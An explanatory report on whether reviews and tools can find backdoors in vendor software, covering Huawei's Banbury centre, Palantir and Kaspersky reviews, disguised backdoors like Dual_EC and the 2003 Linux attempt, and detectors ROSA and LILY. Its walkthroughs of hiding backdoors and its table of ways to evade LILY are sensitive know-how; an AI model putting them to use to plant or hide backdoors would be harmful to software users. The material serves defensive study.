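For about its first six years, the centre did not have all the source code. In 2011 its staff first tried to show that the source code they had reviewed corresponded to the binaries in British networks (binary equivalence). They could not, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British phone companies had bought, and sending that to Banbury. Huawei promised the full code and the means to build it in December 2016, and according to the Oversight Board it appears to have supplied the full code for British products since 2017.

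Huawei may have had an innocent reason for sending only a selection, since the reviewers were there to examine what British customers used. But a hostile vendor could have kept even an undisguised backdoor from the reviewers by leaving it out of the selection.

In May 2016, before Huawei had made that promise, the board advised the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that risks from Huawei were ["sufficiently mitigated"]. The review behind that verdict covered incomplete code that nobody had matched to the installed product. In the *Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance" because the centre's work had exposed problems in how Huawei developed its software.

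By then a team had made the build process repeatable for one product, which connects broadband lines to the network. But no British phone company could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that they did not have. Huawei supplied test versions of further products during 2018, and when the reviewers tried to validate them, they learned why progress was so slow. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings at the time.

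The Oversight Board concluded in March 2019 that, until Huawei repaired its build process, nobody could be confident the centre was examining the exact source code behind the binaries in British networks. Reading the source would therefore miss any backdoor inserted during the build, although the centre also examined some binaries directly.

The position improved in 2019, when the centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. This gave the NCSC confidence that reviewers had inspected those particular products as installed. Huawei committed to providing binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The Oversight Board reported that Huawei had again met expectations for eight builds in 2020.

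This was real progress on the review's most basic weakness, but in 2020 the NCSC still regarded each match as a special project for Britain. It doubted that Huawei could keep producing them, because the company's normal build process did not routinely produce matching binaries. Linking source to binary shows that the reviewers were reading the right program, but, as the board had pointed out in 2019, it provides no assurance that either is secure. Reproducible builds address the separate technical problem of how a tester can establish that link.

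### What Huawei claimed, and what the board wrote

In February 2019 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in Shenzhen that Huawei was "naked" in front of the Banbury centre. The Register's *Roses are red, so is ketchup, 'naked' Huawei tells its critics* quotes him as saying that the delivery of source code and the centre's extensive testing had "verified that there is no backdoor in Huawei's equipment". He added that the NCSC had not found one, and that Britain had long since dealt with the backdoor concerns other countries were raising.

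Xu's statement that the NCSC had found no backdoor is consistent with everything the board published. The board's reports do not support his much stronger claim that the testing had verified there was none. The board did not conclude in its 2016, 2019, 2020 or 2021 reports that Huawei's equipment contains no backdoor. The verdict of limited assurance had been public since July 2018. A month after Xu spoke, the board reported that it had seen no material progress on the problems behind that verdict and that the reviewed code could not be matched to the installed binaries.

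Huawei's critics could also misread the Oversight Board's phrase "limited assurance", which was a judgement on Huawei's engineering and does not imply that anyone suspected a particular product of containing a backdoor. In 2020 the board explained that the phrase referred to whether the centre could go on providing the information that the phone companies and the government needed to manage the risk, not to how secure British networks were at the time. It wrote that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before, and that the centre's findings helped the phone companies to protect them.

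In these reviews, a capable team with years of access found no sign that the Chinese state had caused the flaws it discovered. From 2019, the team could also say for some products that it had reviewed the code they actually ran. This should lower a buyer's suspicion of crude backdoors in those products, but it should do much less to lower suspicion of a carefully disguised flaw, because the code contained so many genuine mistakes that a deliberate one could be hidden among them.

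### A test without Huawei's help

In 2019, Finite State, an American company that analyses the software inside devices, examined Huawei's binaries without Huawei's cooperation. Its automated system unpacked nearly 10,000 firmware images, the packages of software that run a device, for more than 550 Huawei products. Finite State reported that 55% of the images had at least one potential backdoor and that the average device had 102 known vulnerabilities.

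Finite State's "potential" backdoors included built-in passwords and cryptographic keys that could let someone who knew them log in. Like a forgotten debug account, such a feature does not establish that anyone meant to spy on customers. Huawei rejected the study, objecting that Finite State had tested outdated versions and had not consulted Huawei before publishing.

Both objections have some force. A vendor's engineers can explain that a suspicious key is disabled in normal use, which an automated scan of stored files may not show. However, a tester who consults the vendor first gives it a chance to influence the result, and customers often run old versions. Finite State could choose what to examine and publish, but it had no source code and had to infer what many features were for. The Banbury team had source code and access to Huawei's engineers, but for years had to accept the selection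 that Huawei sent. Neither produced evidence of intent, although Finite State's figures and the Banbury centre's long lists of flaws both indicate that Huawei's security engineering was poor.

### What became of the centre

In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on its trade blacklist, which made it harder for the centre's reviewers to obtain testing tools. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. Huawei still owned the centre indirectly, and the safeguards for the centre's independence did not change.

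The sanctions also forced Huawei to replace American components in its products. The board expected the redesigned equipment to take much more work to check, which might limit how many products the centre could cover. In July 2020, after the United States tightened its rules again, the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it was concerned that neither it nor the centre could still provide sufficient assurance about them. The government decided that operators must remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. *Huawei legal notices issued*, a UK government press release from 2022, announced that the government had put this deadline into legal orders to 35 network operators.

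Britain never announced that the reviewers had found a backdoor in Huawei's equipment or ruled one out. It restricted Huawei when changes to the company's supply chain threatened to make the equipment too hard to assess. The review depended on knowing the product well, and a redesign could make much of that knowledge obsolete.

The centre stayed open when the government announced the ban, which covered 5G and left Huawei equipment in other networks. The UK government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* proposed letting operators keep using such equipment only if it had first gone to the Banbury centre, along with whatever information the NCSC required about it and the tools used to produce it. In October 2024 the minister Chris Bryant told Parliament that two deadlines for removing equipment remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Huawei*, 2024).

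Public reporting has stopped, and the board's last published findings cover 2020. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, had decided to shelve the next annual report. The government has since ended the board's work and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a commercial summary of company records, listed the company that holds the centre as still active in 2026, with a routine filing from December 2025. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* gives the company's address as an office village in Banbury.

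The board's reports were valuable mainly because they described failures in detail, including those of the review itself. Now that the reports are no longer published, buyers outside the British government cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise to make all its British releases match the reviewed source code.

### Fraunhofer's review of Palantir

The review of Palantir's software was a single examination for one customer. The Bavarian police had chosen the software to search across their separate databases. In June 2022 they commissioned Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for information security, to check it. Palantir gave the institute the full source code of the then-current version and access to a development environment. The reviewers found no function that would allow data to leave without authorisation.

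This arrangement avoided two of the problems in Banbury, because the institute worked for the buyer rather than belonging to the vendor, and it had the full source code from the start. But Palantir supplied that code and granted the access, so this was also a vendor-controlled test. Access to a development environment, where programmers write, build and try out software, may help reviewers see how the program behaves, but it does not by itself show that the police later installed the same program. To show that, someone has to compare the binary on the police's machines with one built from the reviewed source.

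The finding also doesn't rule out every kind of backdoor, because sending data out is only one thing a backdoor could do. A hidden account could let an outsider search the databases, and a hidden rule could remove a person from the results, without transmitting files to Palantir. A platform for combining police data also needs legitimate functions for importing, sharing and exporting it. Someone with the right permissions could misuse these functions, and a reviewer looking for unauthorised ones might see nothing wrong with the code.

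The evidence is even weaker now because the institute examined the version that was current in 2022, and any update the police have installed since could have added a function that the reviewers never saw. A vendor acting in good faith can make this problem manageable by giving reviewers a list of the changes, which take less time to read than the whole program. With a hostile vendor, the reviewers would first have to confirm that the list is complete. Palantir's customers can also run the software in their own isolated data centres, which limits what a backdoor could do but does not help to detect one.

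The result is still useful to the police, because skilled readers with the full source code would have had a good chance of noticing a crude function that copied files to an outside server. The review shows that experts examined one version and found no unauthorised outflow of data, but without a detection rate for disguised functions in code of this size, it cannot establish that the software was or is free of intentional backdoors.

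### Kaspersky's centres and the problem of updates

Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's antivirus software. Visitors who qualify for a source review can view the code but not change it, and can also view the software's updates and threat-detection rules.

Kaspersky offers a build comparison at most of its centres. A visitor who does it properly can confirm that the code on the screen is the code of a released product, at least if the build tools are trustworthy. The Banbury centre took most of a decade to overcome the same problem. However, a visit to a Kaspersky centre is short, and the comparison does not show whether a flaw in millions of lines of code is intentional.

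The main criticism from outside experts is about what happens after the visit. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised organisations to replace Kaspersky's products. It pointed out that antivirus software has extensive rights over a computer and maintains an encrypted connection to its maker's servers that customers cannot check. A Russian company might therefore attack its customers, willingly or under pressure from the state, or become a tool for others without knowing it. The office did not report finding a backdoor, and Kaspersky called the warning political and said it did not rest on a technical assessment of its products.

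The German office had no technical evidence against the code, but its argument did not need any. An antivirus program needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so its maker can change how it behaves at any time. Even a perfect review of one version therefore gives little protection against an order the company receives later.

The US Department of Commerce banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, having concluded that the safeguards the company had offered were not enough. That September, as Kaspersky left the US market, an update removed its program from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus product. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer to keep customers protected and had written to them about it, but some were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. Although the change was not covert and involved no backdoor, it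 showed that Kaspersky could replace the software on its customers' machines through its ordinary update system, which a source code reviewer would have had no reason to report as suspicious.

Kaspersky can answer that this is true of every antivirus company, and of most software that updates itself. In the German argument, Kaspersky differs from other vendors in which government has power over it. A source review cannot settle which government has that power, and opening more reading rooms would not change which one does.

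### The case for letting the vendor host a review

Vendors have reasonable arguments for such centres. Few companies would hand over their source code without conditions, so rejecting the vendor's terms often means getting no source review. The Banbury building had to meet both Huawei's rules for protecting its code and the government's security requirements.

The centres can also make products safer against attackers other than the vendor. Under pressure from the Banbury reviewers, Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities they reported in 2020. It also worked with phone companies to remove an ageing operating system on which a single flaw could expose everything else running on the same circuit board. They had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving a quarter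 still to deal with. The Oversight Board nevertheless saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software in 2020, so the centre was better at getting particular faults fixed than at changing how the company worked.

Huawei also called for every vendor to face an equally demanding evaluation, in a spokesperson's response to the 2020 report quoted in ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The board described Britain's oversight of Huawei as arguably the toughest in the world. No comparable team has published years of findings about the source code of Huawei's competitors, so the hundreds of flaws do not show that its equipment was worse than theirs. A company that opens its code to a serious review and has the results published may look less trustworthy than one that discloses nothing.

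A buyer should give a vendor some credit for accepting such scrutiny, and more if the vendor cannot choose which products are reviewed or block publication of the findings. In Banbury, facts that Huawei had no interest in publicising, such as the incomplete code and the failed attempts to match it, came out because the government shared control. Kaspersky's visitors and the Bavarian police had advantages that the Banbury team lacked for years, but no independent body has published a comparable account of what went wrong in those reviews.

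## Can expert readers find a backdoor disguised in source code?

Skilled readers with the full source code are less likely to notice a backdoor if the programmer disguised it. In a classroom experiment, students found most of the flaws that their classmates had hidden in a program of about 2,000 lines. Nobody has shown a similar result for a product of tens of millions of lines. Even a perfect reading of Dual_EC, a random number generator that an American government agency standardised in 2006, could not have revealed whether anyone held the key to a backdoor.

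### How code can mislead its readers

The simplest disguise is the deniable backdoor, a planted flaw that looks like an accidental mistake. A reader who spots it will probably report it as an ordinary bug, and the vendor can fix it as one.

A programmer can also split the backdoor between distant parts of the program. One file stores a value that is harmless there, and another file acts on that value under a condition that looks reasonable. Readers who check each file separately will find nothing wrong. Polevod, Shelest and Tkach, in *Cybersecurity from Within*, point out that spreading responsibility for security over several modules makes the boundaries of an audit unclear.

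An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the long fixed numbers that cryptographic programs contain, because these numbers look random to everyone. An attacker who chose such a number in a special way may be able to break the encryption, even though the surrounding code follows a published standard exactly.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest for malicious programs that look innocent. Entrants use C, a language common in operating systems and network equipment, to write a program that does a simple job but secretly misbehaves. According to the contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), an entry earns more points if it is short and easy to read, and if the misbehaviour, once discovered, could pass for a beginner's mistake.

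The 2009 task was to write a program that routes airline luggage but loses or misdirects a bag when a check-in clerk types a certain kind of comment. Sam Blackburn won with a 99-line program that included a filter for swear words. The filter's list of words and their milder spellings was missing one comma. C joins two pieces of text that have no comma between them, so the program replaced "damn" with nine characters instead of four. The extra characters could run past the end of the comment into the field that marks a record for deletion, so a clerk could lose a passenger's bag by swearing in the comment.

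A 71-line runner-up relied on readers overlooking a missing backslash. At one point the program should have checked for C's end-of-text marker, written \0, but it checked for the digit 0 instead. A record disappeared if its comment began with a zero, as in "0ffered passenger compensation".

The 2015 contest, sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, moved to arms control. Linus Åkesson won with a short program that could make an inspector mistake a fake nuclear warhead for a real one, according to the organisation's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The organisation also said there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control software.

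The winning entries prove that clear, tidy code can contain a deliberate flaw that could pass for an innocent mistake. The contest didn't measure how often a reader would miss such a flaw, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious.

### Students who planted and hunted backdoors

Dan Wallach and colleagues at Rice University tested readers with an exercise called Hack-a-Vote. They wrote about 2,000 lines of software for a simplified electronic voting machine and gave it to graduate students in a computer security course, who worked in pairs. Each pair spent two weeks acting as corrupt developers, adding hidden ways to rig or disrupt an election. Each pair then had one week to audit two other pairs' altered programs. The auditors could not compare these programs with the original code, but they had worked on it and could remember it.

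One pair's program added votes for a party only on machines numbered above two, because the pair guessed that testers would set up no more than two. Another activated only after voters had cast a certain number of votes. A subtler hack changed how the program compared candidates' names. If one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, one of them received both candidates' votes and the other was missing from the results.

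Two pairs audited each program. About two-thirds of the hacks were found by both pairs, and all but one of the rest were found by one pair. Neither pair found a hidden start-up option that disrupted the voting machine's link to its control console. On average, then, a single pair found slightly more than 80% of the hacks. Some auditors noticed a change, such as the one to candidates' names, without understanding its effect. Wallach's summary in *Hack-a-Vote* (2008) was that students "will often, but not always, find the hacks".

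If that rate held for a real product, a clean report would lower a buyer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 2%. But the auditors had advantages, the most important being that they knew someone had planted something. They also knew the code's original form, and the code was short, clean and well commented. The rules barred the hackers from rewriting major parts of it.

That knowledge matters. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once they were warned it was there. In everyday work, reviewers may not be looking for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, and most did not at first mention security as a focus. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1% of reviewers' comments addressed security.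 Chromium's reviewers also tended to miss buffer overflows, which are among the easiest flaws to plant and pass off as mistakes.

Even readers hired to find security flaws miss some. Researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to raise more false alarms. Nobody had disguised these vulnerabilities, so the same developers would probably have done worse with flaws that someone had tried to hide.

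### From a classroom to a state-backed vendor

A state-backed vendor can employ specialists for years, test each disguise on its own engineers, and plant several flaws in case reviewers find one. But professional auditors are better equipped than students working part-time, which offsets some of this advantage.

The larger difference is the amount of code. The software in Diebold's voting machines, a real product of the same period, had more than 50,000 lines, about 25 times as many as Hack-a-Vote. An employee of Science Applications International Corporation, which had independently reviewed that software, said it would be easy to hide malicious code there and guessed that the code would have a 99.9% chance of escaping notice.

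The exercise also gives a rough reading speed. Each pair covered about 4,000 lines in a week. If each student spent 20 hours on the audit, the pair read 100 lines per reviewer-hour. At that speed, a professional who reads for 1,600 hours a year would cover 160,000 lines, and a product with 30 million lines would take about 188 reviewer-years. The 20 hours are an assumption, so the table also shows the result for half and double that time.

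| Hours each student spent | Lines per reviewer-hour | Reviewer-years for 30 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 94 |
| 20 | 100 | 188 |
| 40 | 50 | 375 |

Reading such a product once at the middle speed would have taken all 39 employees of the Banbury centre almost five years, even if they had done nothing else. By then the vendor would have replaced much of the code. The estimate is also too low, because it comes from students reading a small program they already knew.

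Reviewers therefore read only part of the code. If they concentrate on the 5% that handles logins, encryption and incoming messages, the work shrinks to about nine reviewer-years, which a well-funded team can manage. But a hostile vendor can guess which parts they will choose. In a language like C, a flaw in one part of a program can often change data that belongs to another, so the vendor can put the backdoor somewhere that seems unrelated to security.

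### The 2003 attempt on Linux

In 2003, someone tried to slip a disguised backdoor into the source code of Linux, the open-source operating system. The developers kept the master copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper and a second copy in another, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. Every approved change had a pointer to the record of its approval. On 5 November, Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no such pointer. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it.

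The change added two lines to wait4, a function that programs call to wait for something to happen. The lines looked like a routine check that returned an error if a program called wait4 with a forbidden combination of options while its user ID was zero. Zero is the ID of "root", the user with unlimited rights. In C, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The inserted code used "= 0", so any program that called wait4 with the forbidden combination became root. C also treats the result of setting a value to zero as "false", so the check never returned its error.

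Other developers worked out the same day what the lines did. McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, admitted that he had missed the single equals sign, although he already knew the change was suspicious. In the same discussion, Szepe (2003) pointed out that extra parentheses around the assignment stopped the compiler from warning about it, but many programmers add parentheses out of habit, so this is a weak sign of intent. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) gives a better reason to rule out a typing error by noting that wait4 has no reason to touch the user ID. The break-in is stronger evidence of intent than either, though nobody has established who was responsible.

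The altered code never reached a release, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, unlike the backdoor that someone planted in the xz compression library in 2024. But the developers caught it through their records, and read the two lines closely only because the approval was missing. Such records work well against an intruder but are much less useful against a vendor that wants the backdoor, because the vendor can approve the change itself.

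### Dual_EC, a backdoor that depends on what someone knows

Programs need random numbers to make encryption keys, and a computer usually stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can work out the keys and break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual_EC, a method for producing such a stream, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in June 2006.

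Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number to get another point. But given only the two points, nobody knows a practical way to find the number. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number s, its state. If x(A) means the x-coordinate of a point A, it works like this:

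1. The generator multiplies P by the old state and takes the x-coordinate as its new state, s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. It multiplies Q by the new state to get r₁ = x(s₁Q), and outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of r₁.
3. It computes the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P), and uses it in the same way to produce more output.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the hidden point s₁Q by d gives d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P. The x-coordinate of s₁P is the next state, s₂, which is enough to compute all later output.

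The attacker first has to recover s₁Q from the output, which is missing two bytes of the point's x-coordinate. A computer can try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of those bytes. Each x-coordinate fits at most two points, and both lead to the same next state. The attacker predicts the next output from each candidate and keeps the candidate whose prediction matches the actual output. Security software sends some of its random numbers openly and uses others as secret keys, so an eavesdropper can use an open one to calculate the keys that follow.

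Reading the code could not reveal whether anyone could do this. An honest designer can derive Q from a public text by a fixed recipe, so that nobody learns d, while a dishonest one can pick a secret number and calculate Q from it. Either way, Q looks like an ordinary point. A suitable d exists for every Q, so the question is whether somebody knows it. Finding d from the published points would require solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

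*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret an attacker would need. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a more open way, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

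In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how someone who knew certain secret numbers could predict the output of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST kept the algorithm and replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". This was a poor reason to keep it, because examining the algorithm could never have produced such evidence. Critics had better reasons to reject it, since it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased.

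The evidence about intent came from leaked documents. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that secret NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. But according to *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), nobody outside the NSA had been able to determine how the agency generated Q.

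Comparing successive versions of the standard might have raised suspicion earlier. In the 2006 version, the backdoor was hard to use if a program mixed in additional input for each request. A change in March 2007 added a step that removed this obstacle. Tanja Lange discovered the addition in January 2014. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, other cryptographers had noticed the step and understood its importance to the backdoor, but had not realised that it was added later.

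### How Juniper's protection failed

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC to the software of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, using its own Q in place of the NSA's. In 2013 the company said the firewalls were safe because they used Dual_EC only to supply starting values for a second random number generator.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from Juniper's binaries and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. It was inside a loop that repeated while a counter was 31 or less. The program set the counter to zero, then called a function to fetch new starting values. That function used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped the loop. The function also left the raw Dual_EC output where the rest of the program expected the finished random numbers.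 Both functions look sensible on their own, and a quick reading supports Juniper's statement.

Other changes in the same 2008 release helped an attacker. The firewalls began to send 32-byte random values at the start of each encrypted connection, up from 20 bytes. An attacker needs to see at least 26 bytes, so the old length would have blocked the attack. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from going above 20 bytes. The firewalls also generated these values in advance, often before the secret keys, which let an eavesdropper calculate the keys from the values. The team installed their own Q on a real firewall and decrypted a single connection using only that connection's traffic.

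Reusing a counter is a common programming mistake, and there are innocent explanations for the other changes too. Together, the changes made an almost ideal backdoor for anyone who knew the secret behind Juniper's Q, but Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether anyone knew it.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software. An intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, and presumably knew the secret behind the new one. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* describes a second, more conventional backdoor in the code that checks passwords for remote logins. Juniper credited an internal code review with the discovery, so reading did expose the intruder's changes. But the faulty loop had been in the product since 2008, and outside researchers described it publicly only after Juniper's announcement gave them a reason to look.

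### Making disguises harder

A vendor can make its code easier to check by keeping the critical parts small. At 100 lines an hour, one person can read a 10,000-line component in two and a half weeks, so a buyer can have it read several times. This works only if the design prevents the rest of the program from interfering with that component. Simplicity helps for the same reason. In the release before Juniper added Dual_EC, only one function could change the counter, so the later fault could not have occurred in that form.

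Coding standards can ban entire classes of mistakes that could disguise a backdoor. A rule against setting a value inside a condition would have prohibited the Linux lines. Some programmers write comparisons with the constant first, as in "0 == x", because the compiler rejects "0 = x". A buyer can refuse code that breaks such rules without proving that anyone meant harm, which weakens the defence that a flaw was accidental. The buyer has to enforce the rules with its own tools, since Huawei's programmers got around their company's ban on unsafe copying functions.

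A buyer can require that vendors generate cryptographic constants with a public recipe that anyone can repeat. NIST could easily have produced a new Q for Dual_EC_DRBG this way. The recipe must leave little room for choice, or a saboteur can try many plausible recipes until one gives a useful weakness. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) found that how hard sabotage is depends partly on what the public requires before it accepts an elliptic curve.

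More readers also help, and Polevod and colleagues recommend having two independent laboratories verify a supplier. If two teams each miss one in five planted flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 25. In practice their mistakes are partly related, because a good disguise exploits habits that most programmers share. A second team therefore helps most if it works differently from the first, for instance by starting from the binary or by using automated tools and AI systems, and if the vendor chooses neither team.

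## How well do automated tools and AI agents find planted backdoors?

Automated tools can check code much faster than people can read it, and the best ones find most of the backdoors in researchers' test sets. The tool ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its set, though not on every run. In early 2026 the best AI agents found about half of a set of simple backdoors in compiled programs. These results are encouraging for detecting crude backdoors, but they are much weaker evidence that tools would find one a vendor had carefully hidden, because researchers either planted the test backdoors themselves or used ones that somebody had already discovered.

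### Fuzzing for odd behaviour instead of crashes

A modern fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and records which branches of the program each new input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches a new branch and changes it further, which lets the fuzzer reach deeper into the program.

This method can find a fixed password that random guessing would almost never hit. A nine-byte password such as "let_me_in" is one of 256⁹ (about 4.7 × 10²¹) possible strings. But a fuzzer can split the password check into nine comparisons of one character each. When the first character is right, the program reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always changes the right character, it needs at most 256 attempts for each one, or 2,304 in all.

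Recognising that an input has set off a backdoor is harder, since fuzzers normally watch for crashes. ROSA instead watches system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program cannot affect anything outside itself without them. In the sudo example, every wrong password should lead to the same few calls that print an error message. If one wrong password makes sudo run a command, the calls will differ.

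ROSA does not know in advance which inputs ought to behave alike, so it estimates this from the route each input takes through the program:

1. It fuzzes the program for one minute and stores inputs that reach different combinations of branches. These represent normal behaviour, since a minute is probably too short to hit a secret trigger.
2. It fuzzes the program again for several hours. For each new input, it looks up the stored input that took the most similar route.
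3. It compares the types of system call that the two inputs caused, and reports the new input if they differ.
4. An expert examines each report, which takes about two minutes.

One report concerned ProFTPD, a file server in which attackers had planted a backdoor. The suspicious input made the server take on root's unlimited rights and open a command shell, which serving files does not require. The input contained the command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ", which was part of the trigger.

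Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on seven real backdoors and ten that a researcher outside the project had planted in widely used open-source programs. Four of the real backdoors came from router manufacturers and three from attacks on open-source servers. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs (87%), and took an hour and a half on average when it succeeded. An expert had to examine about seven reports per run.

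ROSA missed a backdoor in a Belkin router in all ten initial runs. The team then gave the fuzzer simple web requests as starting inputs, because a web address is a convenient place to hide a trigger, and ROSA found the backdoor in seven runs out of ten. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never hit the trigger.

ROSA's weakness is therefore that its fuzzer may not reach the trigger. The team left the 2024 xz backdoor out of the test set because it opens only for someone who can sign a message with the attacker's private key, and no fuzzer can forge that signature in a reasonable time. ROSA would also miss a backdoor like Dual_EC, because an attacker who knows the secret only eavesdrops, and the program behaves the same for everyone.

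ROSA works only on Linux programs for ordinary PC processors. The team could not adapt the software of two video recorders because it depended on missing libraries and the devices' own hardware. ROSA also requires a copy of the program that the tester can run and hours on a powerful computer, so it cannot be used in a reading room where visitors may only look at source code.

### Checking every update

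Even after a buyer has audited one version of a program, the next could contain a backdoor. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents a second tool, LILY, which compares each new version of a program with the one before. Open-source projects could run it on every change to their code, and Linux distribution maintainers could run it on every new release they take in.

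LILY fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. It raises an alarm only if an input causes a combination of system calls that the new version does not produce on a stored collection of ordinary inputs and that the old version does not produce on the same input. LILY then traces the behaviour back to the changed lines. For vsFTPd, a file server that attackers altered in 2011, it reduced 1,407 changed lines to seven, which showed a reviewer that the program was opening a shell to the network.

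The team planted backdoors in 13 open-source programs and ran LILY 20 times on each altered version. It caught 90% of the malicious changes when it checked single changes to the code, and 83% when it checked whole releases. It caught every backdoor at least once. On harmless code, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on single changes and 4.3% of runs on whole releases. Using only one of the two conditions would have raised false alarms in at least 10% of the runs on single changes.

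The false alarms on releases were also concentrated. Forty of the 43 came from two releases of one audio library, and LILY flagged both every time. Running the tool again would not have removed those 40, but a reviewer would have had to investigate only two releases to check them.

The team also considered five ways in which an attacker might evade LILY:

| Evasion | What the attacker does | What the team found |
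|---|---|---|
| Skipping the check | Uses a maintainer's right to bypass automated tests | Possible unless someone outside the project runs LILY |
| Hiding from the fuzzer | Puts the backdoor in code that the fuzzer rarely reaches, or behind a cryptographic check | Ten-minute runs reached about 32% of the relevant lines on average |
| Working in stages | Adds the backdoor, removes it and restores it, as attackers did with PHP in 2021 | LILY caught each addition in 80% of runs |
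| Imitating normal behaviour | Uses only combinations of system calls that the program already makes | Difficult in practice, but the team could not rule it out |
| Poisoning the baseline | Adds a harmless trigger first, so that LILY stores inputs that reach it as normal, and adds the payload later | With 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for single changes and 46% for releases |

A stricter mode discards stored inputs that behave differently in the old and new versions. It defeated the poisoning completely, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for single changes and 18% for releases. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using it on randomly selected updates, so that an attacker cannot know which ones it will check.

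A new block of code that the fuzzer never enters may attract attention, because projects that use fuzzing often publish reports of which code the fuzzer reached. The attackers behind the xz backdoor had the project's fuzzing switched off.

LILY is designed to defend against an outsider or a rogue contributor to an open project. A hostile vendor could use several of these evasions with much less risk, because it decides whether the check runs, which parts of the program the fuzzer exercises, and which inputs count as normal. LILY also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the first version it analysed, so the team recommends auditing that version with ROSA. A buyer would therefore need an independent party with access to the source code of every release to run both tools.

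### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution calculates the trigger instead of searching for it. Consider three lines in which x is a 32-bit number that the user supplies:

```
y = 3 * x + 7
if y == 3010:
    open_shell()
```

A tester who picks values of x at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of opening the shell on each attempt. A symbolic execution engine treats x as an unknown. After the first line, it records that y equals 3x + 7. At the second line, it splits the analysis into two paths, one where y is 3010 and one where it is not. It then gives the equation 3x + 7 = 3010 to a solver, which returns x = 1001. The tester can run the program with that number to confirm that the shell opens.

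As explained earlier, this fails if the first line computes a cryptographic hash of x instead.

Large programs cause a second problem, because each decision that depends on the input can double the number of paths. Fifty such decisions in a row can produce 2⁵⁰ paths, which is more than a million billion. An engine that analysed a million paths a second would need about 36 years. Loops add more paths, since each extra pass creates another.

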